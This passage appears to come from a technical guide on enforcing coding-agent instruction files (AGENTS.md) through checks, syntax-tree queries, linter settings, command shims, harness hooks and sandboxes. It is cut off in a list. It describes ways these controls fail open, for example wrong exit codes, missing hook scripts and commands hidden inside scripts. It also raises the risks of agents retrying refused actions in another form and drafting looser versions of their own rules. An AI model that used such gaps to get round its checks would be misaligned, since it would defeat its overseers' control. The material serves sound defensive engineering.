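ContextCov takes the strict reading and blocks yarn and bun as well as npm. Sharma calls this approach "fail-closed", a security term for systems that deny access in doubtful cases. Sharma argues that wrong blocks are easier to correct than missed violations, and that ambiguity in an instruction file is itself a defect. The author should write down any exceptions to a rule, and a wrong block gives them a reason to do so, which makes the file more precise over time.

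Sharma expects some of these blocks to be wrong. For example, a check might forbid npm everywhere when the developer meant to forbid it only in the `/backend` folder. The harness returns the error to the agent, which can work out that the rule is too broad and propose a correction to the instruction file.

Without careful review, strict reading could weaken the rules it is meant to enforce, because the agent that has just run into a rule also drafts the looser version. Yang and colleagues found that most of the changes to instruction files in their sample received no substantive review. A team that adopts strict reading should require a person to approve any change an agent makes to its own instructions.

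Strict reading also blocks work that the author of the rule would have allowed. In the booking application, R1 is probably meant to keep a single lockfile. `npm view date-fns` only prints package information and can't affect the lockfile. Bun can run tests and scripts as well as install packages, so banning the whole program blocks uses that have nothing to do with R1. Most of the rules in Zarzycki's census are stated without a reason, so a model often can't tell which uses a rule was meant to block.

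TellOnce, by contrast, creates no active rule if it can't determine what a correction means or where it applies. When a check lacks evidence, it returns "unknown", which neither counts as compliance nor blocks the agent. This avoids wrong blocks, but a user may believe the agent has learned a rule when it hasn't.

A team doesn't have to choose one approach for every rule, or even for every case under one rule. It can block what the text clearly forbids and give a milder verdict where the text is silent:

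| Command | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm install date-fns` | Block | R1 rules out npm, and this command installs a package |
| `yarn add date-fns` | Warn | It does the same job, but R1 doesn't mention yarn |
| `bun test` | Allow | It runs tests and installs nothing |
| `npm view date-fns` | Allow | It only prints information |

The choice between a narrow and a strict reading should also depend on how much harm a missed violation would do. A narrow reading of R1 does little harm, but a rule against changing the production database should be read strictly, even if that sometimes stops a harmless command.

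### The survey of 723 repositories

The first version of the ContextCov paper, from February 2026, tested this extraction on 723 GitHub repositories. Sharma selected the ones with the most stars from a collection of 1,925 that had instruction files. The median instruction file in the selected repositories had 603 words. ContextCov found 51,490 text items in these files, of which 48,921 contained text it could use. It produced 46,316 checks, or about 64 per repository, and ran them on the repositories.

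| Kind | Checks | Share of all checks | Checks that found a violation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source code | 13,183 | 28% | 32% |
| Command | 12,080 | 26% | 31% |
| Structure | 9,111 | 20% | 29% |
| Meaning | 11,942 | 26% | 3% |
| All | 46,316 | 100% | 24% |

The checks reported more than 500,000 violations, and 81% of repositories had at least one. A few rules accounted for most of the violations.

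ContextCov produced nine checks for every ten text items, but in Zarzycki's census only a little over half of the statements in instruction files were rules. This gap suggests that ContextCov turned some descriptions into rules, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies divided the text differently and one item can contain several rules. Even after selecting their instructions first, Voria and colleagues got an accepted script for only 62.9% of them.

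The 81% comes from a survey of existing code in repositories that had no record of which parts agents wrote, so it doesn't measure how often agents disobey. Sharma argues that the existing code is still informative because agents imitate the patterns they find there. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. A team may also write a rule because its old code does the opposite. If the booking application's developers added R2 after years of using `.then()`, a check would report hundreds of violations even if every agent had followed the rule since.

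Sharma also did not check in that version whether the alarms were correct. The paper reports that 99.997% of the generated programs were valid, but this means only that they had no syntax errors, so a program that enforces the wrong rule would still count as valid. The 3% for rules about meaning is just as hard to interpret, because the code may have followed these rules or the model judge may have missed violations. Only checking a sample by hand could show which.

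A small error rate could also produce the 81%. If every repository had 64 checks and no code broke any rule, but each check independently had a 2.6% chance of raising a false alarm, then 1 − (1 − 0.026)^64, or about 81%, of repositories would have at least one alarm. The real checks raised alarms much more often than 2.6% of the time, so this calculation doesn't show that the violations were false, but it does mean that the share of repositories with an alarm is weak evidence about how well projects follow their rules.

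The results for commands are the hardest to explain. ContextCov's command checks examine a program that is about to run, but nothing is running in a stored repository. Sharma reports violations for 31% of these checks without explaining which commands they received. ContextCov may have taken commands from build scripts and configuration files, which often contain lines such as `npm install`. If so, the 31% reflects what developers wrote in those files, and some of the lines may be for situations the rule was never meant to cover.

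## Checking source code with syntax-tree queries

R2, "Prefer async/await to `.then()`", is the only one of the booking application's rules that a check can test one file at a time. The simplest check, searching each file for the text `.then(`, would match comments that contain this text as well as the function calls that R2 is about.

### The same line as text and as a tree

This line from the booking application fetches a room from the server and then displays it:

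```typescript
getRoom(id).then(show);
```

For a text search, the line is a row of 23 characters. A parser uses the grammar of the language to turn it into a syntax tree like this one, which leaves out the punctuation and the inside of `getRoom(id)`:

```
expression_statement
  call_expression
    function: member_expression
      object: call_expression          getRoom(id)
      property: property_identifier    then
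    arguments: arguments
      identifier                       show
```

The outer `call_expression` is the call that R2 discourages. It calls a `member_expression`, which is code that uses a dot to access a member, here the `then` member of whatever `getRoom(id)` returns. Labels such as `object:` and `property:` are fields that record the role of each part.

A text search for `.then(` also finds comments and error messages that contain those characters. It misses `.then (show)`, with a space before the parenthesis, although the parser builds the same tree for it as for `.then(show)`. A more complex search pattern can allow for spaces, but separating code from comments and strings requires writing most of a parser.

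Text searches are still useful as a fast first pass. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeShield, a scanner that Meta uses to find insecure patterns in code written by models. Its first stage uses lightweight pattern matching, takes about 60 milliseconds, and is enough for about 90% of inputs. The rest go to a more thorough analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds. A check for R2 could similarly skip any file that doesn't contain the word "then".

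### Tree-sitter

ContextCov's source checks use Tree-sitter, an open-source parsing library with a separate grammar for each language. ContextCov includes grammars for Python, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go and Rust. Grammars can name the same construct differently (a call is a `call_expression` in JavaScript but a `call` in Python), so a query written for one language doesn't work for another.

Tree-sitter can also parse broken code, such as a file that an agent saves halfway through an edit. According to Tree-sitter's *Query Syntax*, the parser puts an `ERROR` node around text it can't parse and continues with the rest of the file. If it can repair the code by assuming a missing symbol, such as a semicolon, it inserts a zero-width `MISSING` node. A query for `ERROR` nodes doesn't find `MISSING` nodes, so a check has to query for both. If it finds either, it should report that it may have missed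 something instead of passing the file.

Tree-sitter records where each node starts and ends, both in bytes and as a row and column, so a check can give the agent the exact line number. Tree-sitter counts rows from zero, while editors and git count lines from one, so a check that doesn't add one to the row will report the line above.

### A query for R2

A Tree-sitter query describes the shape of the nodes to find. Each pair of parentheses contains a node type and, optionally, patterns for the node's children. This query finds calls to a member named `then`:

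```
(call_expression
  function: (member_expression
    property: (property_identifier) @name)
  (#eq? @name "then")) @call
```

The words beginning with `@` label the nodes to return to the check. The line with `#eq?` is a predicate, a further condition on a match, which keeps only the calls where the member's name is exactly "then". According to Tree-sitter's *Predicates*, the bindings that make the library usable from other languages apply these conditions, while the core library, written in C, does not. A check that called the C library directly without applying the predicate would flag every method call in the project.

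Suppose the team runs the query on this file from `src/ui`:

```typescript
 1  import { getRoom } from "../services/rooms";
 2  import { chain } from "../services/chain";
 3  import { show, tour } from "./screen";
 4
 5  // Old version: getRoom(id).then(show)
 6  export function openRoom(id: string) {
 7    getRoom(id).then(show);
 8  }
 9
10  export function startTour() {
11    tour.then("Pick a room");
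12  }
13
14  export function reopenRoom(id: string) {
15    chain(getRoom(id), show);
16  }
```

The query reports lines 7 and 11:

| Line | What the code does | Query | Correct? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mentions `.then()` in a comment | No match | Yes |
| 7 | Chains `.then()` onto a Promise | Match | Yes |
| 11 | Adds a step to a guided tour of the app | Match | No, a false positive |
| 15 | Chains `.then()` inside a helper function | No match | No, a false negative |

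R2 is about Promises, JavaScript's objects for results that will arrive later. The `tour` object on line 11 isn't a Promise. It holds a list of instructions for new users, and its `then` method adds another instruction to the list.

On line 15, the chaining happens in a different file, where `chain` contains the `.then()` call:

```typescript
export const chain = <T>(promise: Promise<T>, next: (value: T) => void) =>
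  promise.then(next);
```

If the check also runs on that file, it flags the helper once but none of the functions that use it. The team could add a pattern for calls to `chain`, but an agent could write another helper under a different name, and syntax alone can't always show what a function ends up doing.

### What type information adds

The syntax tree shows that `tour` is a name followed by a dot, but it doesn't show the type of the object it refers to. The TypeScript compiler determines the type from the declarations. A check that uses the compiler can find calls named `then` as before, look up the type of the object in front of the dot, and keep only the matches where the type is a Promise. This removes the false positive on line 11.

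Android Lint, the standard tool for finding faults in Android code, has checks that work this way. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique et al., 2026) reprints one that flags code giving a secure random-number generator a fixed starting value, which makes the numbers predictable. The check selects calls to a method named `setSeed`, confirms that the method belongs to the class `SecureRandom`, and then tests whether the value is a constant. Without the class check, it would also flag calls to `setSeed` methods on unrelated classes.

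Getting type information takes much longer than parsing one file, because the compiler has to load the project and the packages it uses. Type information is also less reliable when the code is half edited, and it's no use to the check when a TypeScript value has the type `any`. Types also don't help with line 15, which calls a helper and contains no `.then()`.

For R2, the plain query is probably good enough. When code awaits an object with a `then` method, JavaScript treats the object as a kind of Promise, so developers have good reason to avoid the name for anything else. A rule about a more common name, such as `get` or `send`, would produce far more false positives if the query had no type information.

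### Why "prefer" calls for a warning

Even a correct match doesn't prove that the agent did something wrong, because an instruction to prefer `await` over `.then()` allows exceptions. In JavaScript, a constructor (the function that sets up a new object) can't use `await`, so `.then()` may be the simplest option for a component that has to start loading its data there. A check that blocked the edit would force the agent to restructure working code.

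In the invented month of agent work, each breach of R2 took five minutes to repair, so the team loses little if an agent ignores a warning. The warning can come back to the agent with the result of its edit:

```
src/ui/openRoom.ts:7: AGENTS.md prefers async/await to .then().
Change this call if the surrounding function can be async.
```

The agent can then change the line or leave it.

### Existing linter rules come first

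Before writing its own query, a team should check whether its linter already includes a suitable rule that it can switch on. If a rule is close but not quite right, the team should try changing its options, and generate a new check only if that doesn't work either. Other projects have already run the existing rules on far more code than one team can, and someone else maintains them when the language changes.

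R2 is an easy case. ESLint, the most common linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, has an add-on called eslint-plugin-promise with a rule for exactly this preference. Once the team has installed the add-on, one line switches the rule on and makes it a warning:

```javascript
rules: { "promise/prefer-await-to-then": "warn" }
```

Many rules have no such match. Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Manual?*, compared Google's style guide for Java with the rules of the linter Checkstyle, and its guide for JavaScript with the rules of ESLint:

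| | Java and Checkstyle | JavaScript and ESLint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switching on a rule is enough | 7 (10%) | 15 (10%) |
| The rule also needs options | 42 (62%) | 45 (30%) |
| No rule exists | 19 (28%) | 89 (60%) |
| All standards | 68 | 149 |

Some standards have no linter rule because checking them requires information the linter can't access. For example, Checkstyle can't enforce a Java standard that forbids a certain kind of import, because it can't open the imported file. In other cases the linter covers only some variants of a standard. Google's guides are famous and mostly about style, which linters are designed to check. Instruction files contain more project-specific rules, so linters probably cover a smaller share of their rules.

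Finding the right setting can be hard even when it exists. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 Stack Overflow questions and found 90 about matching linters to coding standards. In 40 of these, the asker didn't know whether the linter could check the standard, and in the other 50, the asker couldn't work out the settings. One asker wanted ESLint's rule on comment spacing to allow for special comments and tried the `exceptions` option, but the right option was `markers`.

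### Compiling a standard into linter settings

Zhang and colleagues built LintCFG, which uses a language model to find these settings automatically. LintCFG first translates both the coding standard and the linter's documentation into an intermediate language, which makes them easier to compare, and then generates a configuration file.

In that language, every rule begins with "Mandatory" or "Optional". The things it concerns are in square brackets, and a few fixed words express the relation between them. R2 might become:

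```
Optional: No [ThenCall] for [Promise]
```

The model translates the linter's documentation once. After that, LintCFG handles each coding standard in five steps:

1. The model translates the standard into the intermediate language, leaving out examples and explanations.
2. It selects linter rules whose general description matches.
3. It picks the options and values for those rules.
4. It compares the result with the standard again and drops any setting that differs in strictness, in the things it applies to or in meaning.
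5. It writes the remaining settings in the linter's own format.

LintCFG includes step 4 because the model tends to collect as many settings as it can. In one example, the model found a Checkstyle option for a standard about blank lines, but the option applied to different parts of the file than the standard did, so LintCFG dropped it.

To score LintCFG, Zhang and colleagues had four experienced programmers write the correct settings for both style guides, which took 302 hours. In the scores below, a setting is correct only if its rule, option and value are all correct. Precision is the share of LintCFG's settings that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct settings that it found.

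| | Java and Checkstyle | JavaScript and ESLint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standards handled correctly | 72.1% | 71.1% |
| Precision | 69.3% | 75.6% |
| Recall | 70.3% | 63.0% |

The best of six simpler prompting methods handled 38.2% of the Java standards and 28.2% of the JavaScript ones correctly. When Zhang and colleagues removed the intermediate language but kept the other steps, their full method's Java score fell from 72.1% to 51.5%, so translating into that language accounts for much of the improvement over simpler prompting. All these figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer model would probably do better.

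The 71.1% for JavaScript is only about 11 points higher than the score of a program that never proposed anything. Such a program would score 60%, because only 60 of the 149 standards have a matching ESLint rule. At least 46 of the model's 106 successes therefore consisted of correctly proposing nothing. Still, proposing nothing is not easy for a model. When it received only a list of ESLint's rule names, fewer than 8% of the settings it proposed were correct.

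Zhang and colleagues also tested whether LintCFG's suggestions help people configure Checkstyle. Fourteen Checkstyle users each tried to configure six standards, and half of the users received the suggestions. They got 95.2% of the configurations completely right, compared with 23.8% for the others, and took 227 seconds per standard instead of 338. Since LintCFG gets more than a quarter of standards wrong, the suggestions for these six were probably better than average. The experiment therefore measures how much good suggestions help, but not whether a developer would notice a bad one. Someone should still read the documentation of each suggested rule, because the names can mislead. One participant, working on a standard about where the braces of an empty block go, chose a Checkstyle rule called `EmptyBlock`, which checks for something else.

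### Generating a new check from a description

If no existing rule fits, the team can ask a model to write a check. Earlier systems gave the model more than a description of the rule. KNighter generates checks for C code from patches that fixed past bugs, and AutoChecker generates checks for Java from a description and a set of tests. A team with a new line in AGENTS.md usually has neither patches nor tests. Showing the model the tests also lets it write a check that recognises the test cases without implementing the rule.

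Fakorede and colleagues built a benchmark called LintBench to measure how well models write checks from descriptions. They started with 478 checks from Android Lint, each with a short description for developers and its original tests. They discarded any check whose tests still passed when they replaced it with an empty one, and any whose description left out something the tests required. This left 113 checks. A generated check counts as a success if it compiles and passes the original tests.

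They tested four models from the first half of 2026. The table gives the percentage of the 113 checks that each model got right:

| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts | Five calls with error messages | Error messages and documentation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 61.1% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.1% | 47.8% | 66.4% | 75.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 13.3% | 38.1% | 49.6% | 69.0% |
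| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 14.3% | 31.9% | 50.4% | 56.6% |

In the last two columns, the model could revise its check up to four times after seeing compiler errors and messages from failed tests, but it never saw the test code.

The 85% figure is for a model given a description and a good test suite. A team that has written only one sentence has no failed-test messages to give the model, and if it generates five checks, it has no tests for finding out which one works. It can still pass compiler errors back to the model, so its results would probably be better than the first column but well short of the last. Writing a few examples of code that follows the rule and code that breaks it is therefore worth the time before generating any checks.

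Most first attempts by the two weaker models failed to compile. In about half of the compile failures without feedback, the model had called a function that doesn't exist in Android Lint or misused a real one. Error messages and documentation largely solve this problem. Claude and Gemini produced compiling versions of 99% of the checks when they had both.

What remains is harder to fix. Across all the runs with error messages, 441 checks compiled but never passed their tests:

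| Failure | Checks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported nothing | 212 | 48.1% |
| Caught some violations and missed others | 170 | 38.5% |
| Flagged the wrong code | 1 | 0.2% |
| Crashed | 25 | 5.7% |
| Wrong message or location | 16 | 3.6% |
| Other | 17 | 3.9% |

Fakorede and colleagues count the top three rows, which make up 87% of the total, as false negatives. Documentation didn't reduce these failures, since it explains how to write a check but not when a particular check should fire. More attempts didn't help much either. Giving Gemini ten calls instead of five fixed none of its 16 remaining failures.

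For a team, a check that reports nothing is worse than one that crashes, because somebody will notice the crash.

LintBench probably understates the number of false positives. Fakorede and colleagues loosened many of the original tests so that a check could pass with different wording or at a different location, and the loosened tests don't detect extra alarms. Only some tests still include clean code that the check must not flag.

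The quality of the description mattered a lot. On the 35 checks that Fakorede and colleagues had rejected by hand, the four models with full support succeeded only 12.1% of the time. Some of these checks had tests that depended on other checks, but many had incomplete descriptions. One was about naming analytics events but referred to outside documentation for the naming rules. R2 would be a better description if it mentioned constructors and stated whether `.catch()`, the matching method for errors, also counts.

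Checks that combined several kinds of file, such as source code and screen layouts, passed 55.3% of the time, compared with 66.3% for checks on source code alone. A rule that covers both code and layouts may be easier to enforce as two checks. Cost matters little by comparison, since each working check cost between 12 and 35 cents to generate in the runs with error messages.

### Checking the changes or the whole repository

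ContextCov can run its source checks on the whole repository, on the differences between two versions, or only on changes that the agent hasn't yet staged for a commit.

Running a new check on the whole repository usually turns up many old violations. In Sharma's trial on 300 programming tasks, the checks raised 5,435 alarms on the existing code of twelve repositories, or about 450 per repository. Agents that worked without the checks left an average of 0.62 violations in each finished change, or about 186 in total, so there were about 29 old alarms for every new violation. An agent that received the full list after a task would have to find any mistakes of its own among hundreds of old ones. It might also start repairing the old code, which would mix a small bug fix with many unrelated edits.

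Checking only the changes avoids this. The check still has to parse the whole file, because a changed line such as `}).then(() => {` means nothing by itself. It then compares the position of each match with the lines that git lists as added:

```python
def new_breaches(matches, added_lines):
    # Tree-sitter counts rows from 0, git counts lines from 1
    return [m for m in matches if m.name_row + 1 in added_lines]
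```

Here `name_row` is the row of the word `then`, which the query labelled `@name`. Using the whole call would be a mistake because it includes everything inside the parentheses, which can be dozens of lines. An agent that edited one of those lines would get a warning about an existing `.then()` that someone else wrote.

The method can report old violations again when code moves. If an agent wraps an old function in an `if` statement and indents its contents, git lists every indented line as new. The check can instead count the matches in the file before and after the edit and warn only if the number went up. This misses a new `.then()` if the agent removes another in the same edit, but that hardly matters for a preference like R2.

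An edit can also turn an unchanged line into a violation. Suppose the check uses types, and an agent changes `tour` into a real Promise in `screen.ts`. Line 11 of the other file now breaks R2, but a check limited to changed lines won't report it. A nightly run over the whole repository would catch this, and its results should go to a developer, who can decide which old violations are worth fixing.

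## Intercepting commands before they run

A check on source code can run after the agent saves a file, because the agent can still change the code, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs. By the time a check finds npm's lockfile in the booking application, npm has already installed the packages, and a command that deletes data may be impossible to undo. A check on commands therefore has to run before the command does. It can run in the harness, which passes the command to the shell, or at the point where the shell looks for the program.

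### How a shell finds a program

A shell is the program that reads a line of text and starts the programs named in it. When the agent runs `npm install date-fns`, the shell splits the line into the name `npm` and the arguments `install` and `date-fns`. To find npm on the disk, it searches a list of folders called PATH, which might look like this:

```
/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin
```

PATH is an environment variable, a named setting that a program normally passes on to any program it starts. It lists folders, separated by colons. To run `npm`, the shell searches these folders from left to right and starts the first program it finds with that name.

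A shim takes advantage of this order. It is a small program with the same name as a real command, in a folder at the front of PATH:

```
/app/.contextcov/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin
```

The shell now finds the shim before it reaches the real npm. ContextCov creates one shim for each program that its checks cover. The one for npm is a very short script:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
exec python -m contextcov.shim npm "$@"
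```

Here `"$@"` stands for all the arguments, so the script passes the name `npm` and everything after it to ContextCov's Python code. According to Sharma, that code then works in four steps:

1. It loads the checks for npm from the JSON file of rules.
2. It runs each check on the arguments and the environment variables.
3. If a check fails, it prints an error naming the rule and exits with code 1, the usual sign that a command has failed. The real npm never starts.
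4. If every check passes, it finds the real npm and starts it with the original arguments.

In the last step, ContextCov finds the real `npm` by using `which -a` to list every match on PATH instead of only the first. Running `npm` by name would start the shim again. The real program then runs, and the agent sees its normal output with no sign that a check ran.

### Hooks in the harness

A hook runs earlier, before the shell has received the command. The makers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) all document hooks of this kind, and *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists similar ones in OpenHands, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf. A developer registers a script in a settings file, along with a pattern that selects the tools it applies to. Before each matching tool call, the harness starts the script and sends it a description of the call. In simplified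 form, a hook in Claude Code might receive this:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "npm install date-fns" },
  "cwd": "/app"
}
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, and `cwd` is the current folder. The three harnesses differ in some details:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event before a tool call | `PreToolUse` | `PreToolUse` | `BeforeTool` |
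| How the script refuses | Exit code 2, or JSON with the decision "deny" | Exit code 2, or JSON with the decision "deny" | JSON with the decision "deny" |

A refusal also carries a reason, which, as *YUL* (2026) notes, the model receives in place of the command's result.

Exit codes are easy to get wrong because they work differently in shims and hooks. ContextCov's shim blocks npm by exiting with code 1, which works because nothing else will start the real program. Anthropic warns that if a Claude Code hook exits with 1 and prints no valid decision, Claude Code treats the hook as having failed and runs the command anyway. If a developer moved a working check from a shim to a hook without changing the exit code, the check would detect npm but still let it run.

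By default, Claude Code also runs the command if the hook's script is missing or takes too long. Setting `onFailure` to "block" stops the command instead. This makes sense for important rules, but a broken script will then block every command the hook covers.

According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex required a person to review and trust each hook, except those an administrator managed. It skipped a hook whose definition had changed until someone trusted it again, so a team that edited its R1 hook would have had no check until then. Codex didn't yet support hooks that answer "ask". It marked such a hook as failed and continued with the tool call, so a command meant to need approval would have run without it.

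OpenAI's page also said that Codex intercepted only simple shell calls, and called the mechanism "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". The feature has since changed, and Vaughan (2026) reports in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* that the August release can run hooks in the background. Background hooks suit logging, but a check that may refuse a command has to finish before the command starts.

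Hooks can examine file edits as well as commands. *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* (Palencia, Wotherspoon and Patel, 2026) includes an example hook that searches the text of each edit for signs of a secret, such as an API key, and blocks the edit if it finds any. One of the patterns is the word "password", so the hook would also stop an agent from writing the booking application's login form. The example is a reasonable demonstration, but a team that copied it unchanged would soon have to narrow the pattern.

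### Permission rules

A simple prohibition may not need a script. In Claude Code, a developer can list commands under allow, ask or deny. Adding the pattern `Bash(npm *)` to the deny list blocks every npm command.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Anthropic notes that a more specific rule doesn't take precedence. If the booking team denies `Bash(npm *)` and allows `Bash(npm view *)`, Claude Code still refuses `npm view date-fns`. To permit it, the team would have to deny the installing commands individually or use a hook that can distinguish them from other npm commands.

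Codex has rules that match the first words of a command. *Policy-as-Code for Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) includes an example rule that forbids `rm`, which deletes files, and another that requires a person's approval before `git push` or `git reset`. The second rule includes a justification explaining why approval is necessary.

Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for a hard allow or deny, because a hook's optional `if` filter, which decides whether the script runs, is only best-effort. A script is still better when the decision depends on something a pattern can't express, such as which folder the agent is in.

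### What a hook and a shim can examine

Hooks and shims examine the same action at different moments, so each has information that the other lacks.

| | Hook | Shim |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the command | The text the model wrote | The arguments after the shell has interpreted the text |
| Edits made with the harness's file tools | Yes | No |
| Commands started inside a script | No | Yes, for the programs it wraps |
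| Programs covered | Any that the agent names in a command | Only those with a shim, when something looks them up by name |

When an agent runs `npm install "$PACKAGE"`, the hook receives the command with the variable name `$PACKAGE` in it. The shell then replaces the variable with its value, so the shim receives the actual package name. This makes no difference for R1, but a rule against one particular package would need the value.

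Suppose the agent runs `bash setup.sh`, and the script calls npm. The hook receives only the name of the script. When the script reaches the npm line, the shell running it searches PATH and finds the shim, which can block the call.

This wider coverage can also cause false positives. Some packages run their own scripts during installation, and these scripts may call npm. If an agent followed R1 and ran `pnpm add`, the installation could still fail because the shim blocked a command the agent never chose. A developer would have to add an exception, and the agent might not understand the failure if the package's script hides the shim's message.

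Even where shims are in place, a hook is useful, mainly for intercepting file edits. One of Anthropic's example hooks blocks edits to three protected locations, including `package-lock.json`, npm's lockfile. That hook wouldn't enforce R1 by itself, because it runs only when the agent uses the harness's editing tools, and npm writes its lockfile without them.

For the booking application, a hook is the simpler choice for R1 if everyone uses the same harness. Shims make more sense if developers use several harnesses or if many of the project's commands run inside scripts. Neither is enough for R4, which also needs a record of earlier actions.

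### R1, command by command

R1 is only four words, "Use pnpm, not npm", but a check has to return a result for every npm command an agent might run. In the table, "open" means the rule's wording and its probable purpose, to keep a single lockfile, don't settle whether the command should be allowed.

| Command | Under R1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `pnpm add date-fns` | Allow | R1 calls for pnpm |
| `npm install date-fns` | Block | It installs a package with npm |
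| `npm ci` | Block | It installs everything listed in npm's lockfile |
| `cd web && npm install` | Block | The second command on the line installs with npm |
| `git commit -m "Replace npm install"` | Allow | The words are part of a message |
| `npm view date-fns` | Allow | It only prints information |
| `npm test` | Open | It uses npm but only starts the project's tests |
| `npm install -g typescript` | Open | It installs a program for the whole computer and leaves the project's lockfile alone |
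| `npx eslint src` | Open | npx comes with npm and may download a tool, but doesn't add it to the project |
| `yarn add date-fns` | Open | R1 doesn't mention yarn |

A hook that searches the whole line for "npm install" would mistakenly match the commit message. A shim for npm wouldn't run, because the shell starts only git. The line beginning with `cd` is also easier for a shim, which receives `install` as npm's argument. A hook first has to split the line into two commands.

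Because ContextCov reads unclear rules strictly, it would block every open command in the table that uses npm or yarn. It would be better for the author to rewrite R1 as "Use pnpm, not npm or yarn, to change the project's packages. Other npm commands are fine." The new rule allows `npm test` and the installation for the whole computer, and it blocks yarn. It probably allows `npx` too, since `npx` doesn't change the project's packages.

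### Strict reading to allow, broad reading to refuse

A check can misread a command even when the rule is clear. Shell syntax has variables, quotation marks, several ways to join commands and many programs that start other programs, so it is hard to work out what a line will do. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, argues that a harness should use different standards for allowing and refusing commands. It should run a command without asking only if it interprets every character exactly as the shell will, and it should refuse a command that might do the forbidden thing. Commands that meet neither standard go to a person.

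The doubt here is about what the command will do, unlike the earlier question of how strictly to interpret R1, which was about what the author meant.

The principle fits into a short check on npm's arguments:

```python
CHANGES = {"install", "i", "add", "ci", "update", "uninstall"}

def check_npm(args):
    if CHANGES & set(args):                     # broad: anywhere in the line
        return "block"
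    if len(args) == 2 and args[0] == "view":    # strict: exactly this form
        return "allow"
    return "ask"
```

The first test blocks the command if any argument is one of the listed words. It checks every position because npm accepts options before the action, as in `npm --prefix web install`. The second test allows only `view` followed by one more word. Everything else goes to a person, including `npm test`, which the team could allow once it has rewritten R1.

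Both tests flag some harmless commands. The first blocks installations for the whole computer, as well as `npm view install`, which only requests information about a package named `install`. The second triggers a question about `npm view date-fns version`, which prints a version number. These mistakes lead to an extra request or a slightly different command, which is tolerable for R1.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that developers who face constant approval requests may start approving them without reading. In one case Joshi saw, requests about harmless commands pushed a person towards a more permissive setting. Anyone applying the principle should therefore extend the list of allowed forms as ordinary commands turn up. Joshi prefers listing allowed forms to listing unsafe syntax, because commands with new kinds of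 syntax then need approval instead of running by default.

Some checks, such as ContextCov's command checks, can only allow or block a command and cannot prompt a person for a decision. For unattended work, Joshi recommends immediately refusing anything that would need a person's answer, and saying that nobody is there to answer.

The evidence for the principle is limited. Joshi derived it mainly from building one harness, Crewroom, and testing ten others by hand. Crewroom itself sometimes runs commands it hasn't read exactly, without asking, which suggests the principle is difficult to follow fully. The argument for the principle is still sound, because wrongly allowing a command often does much more harm than wrongly questioning one.

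### What a refusal should tell the agent

A bare "denied" leaves the model to guess what went wrong. Joshi writes that it invites retries and workarounds, and recommends that every refusal name what refused the command and state that the action didn't happen. For R1, the message could be:

```
BLOCKED by the project's check for R1. npm did not run.
Rule: "Use pnpm, not npm." (AGENTS.md)
Use instead: pnpm add date-fns
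```

The last line should fit the command. `npm install date-fns` corresponds to `pnpm add date-fns`, but `npm install` without a package name corresponds to `pnpm install`. A check that always suggested `pnpm add` would lead some agents to a second error. If the check can't translate the command, it can quote the rule and leave out the last line.

A hook in Claude Code or Codex could also rewrite the command and let the agent continue. For R1, refusing the command seems better because the model then has the correction in its prompt and can use pnpm next time. The team also doesn't have to depend on the hook translating every option correctly.

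For rules where no alternative exists, Joshi suggests that the message also tell the agent not to look for another way. It is unknown whether this works. Joshi lists as an open question whether models retry a refused action in another form, and says the text can discourage such retries but can't prevent them.

### agent-guard, a deployed example

Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* shows what these ideas look like in regular use. Magpie is a framework for agents that help maintain open-source projects, and its guard mainly checks `git` and `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. Among other things, it refuses:

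- a comment that notifies anyone other than the author of the proposed change or issue;
- a public change that names a security flaw in its title or description, which could reveal the flaw before the project is ready to announce it;
- a commit that credits the agent as co-author in a project that uses a different form of attribution.

Magpie doesn't rely on the prompt to enforce these rules because, according to its documentation, even a single unwanted comment is public by the time anyone notices it. The refusal message includes a specific correction, such as writing a person's username in code formatting so that GitHub doesn't notify them.

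The guard splits a line into separate commands as the shell would, so it also checks the second command in `cd web && git push`. If it can't parse a line that mentions `git` or `gh`, it blocks the line and suggests simpler quoting. It lets other lines it can't parse run, which limits the disruption from interpreting commands broadly. Whoever launches the agent can switch off all the guards at once, but no command the agent writes can do so.

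One program makes all the decisions, and a small adapter connects it to each of ten harnesses. The adapters are needed because similar hooks can behave differently. Junie, for example, sends its hooks the same kind of input as Claude Code but ignores Claude Code's JSON refusal, so a hook copied from Claude Code to Junie would run but block nothing. Most adapters also let commands through if the guard's program is missing. Magpie therefore recommends testing the guard after installation with a command it should refuse. For R1, `npm install --dry-run` would work, since it changes nothing even if the guard fails to block it.

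### Guardrails and sandboxes

A list of forbidden commands is always incomplete, because many different commands can have the same effect. This matters little for R1, since an agent that receives a clear refusal has no particular reason to avoid pnpm. Sharma designed ContextCov to stop mistakes by well-meaning agents like this one, and states that it isn't designed to stop malicious ones. Sharma also assumes that authorised maintainers wrote the instructions and that the repository contains nothing hostile.

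Rules that must never fail need a control that doesn't depend on recognising the command. A sandbox run by the operating system applies the same limits to a process whatever command started it. NVIDIA explains the difference: a harness can inspect a tool call beforehand, but it has no control over the program once it has started, whereas the operating system's limits also cover every process which that program starts. NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory:

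- no network access except to approved addresses;
- no writing outside the project's folder;
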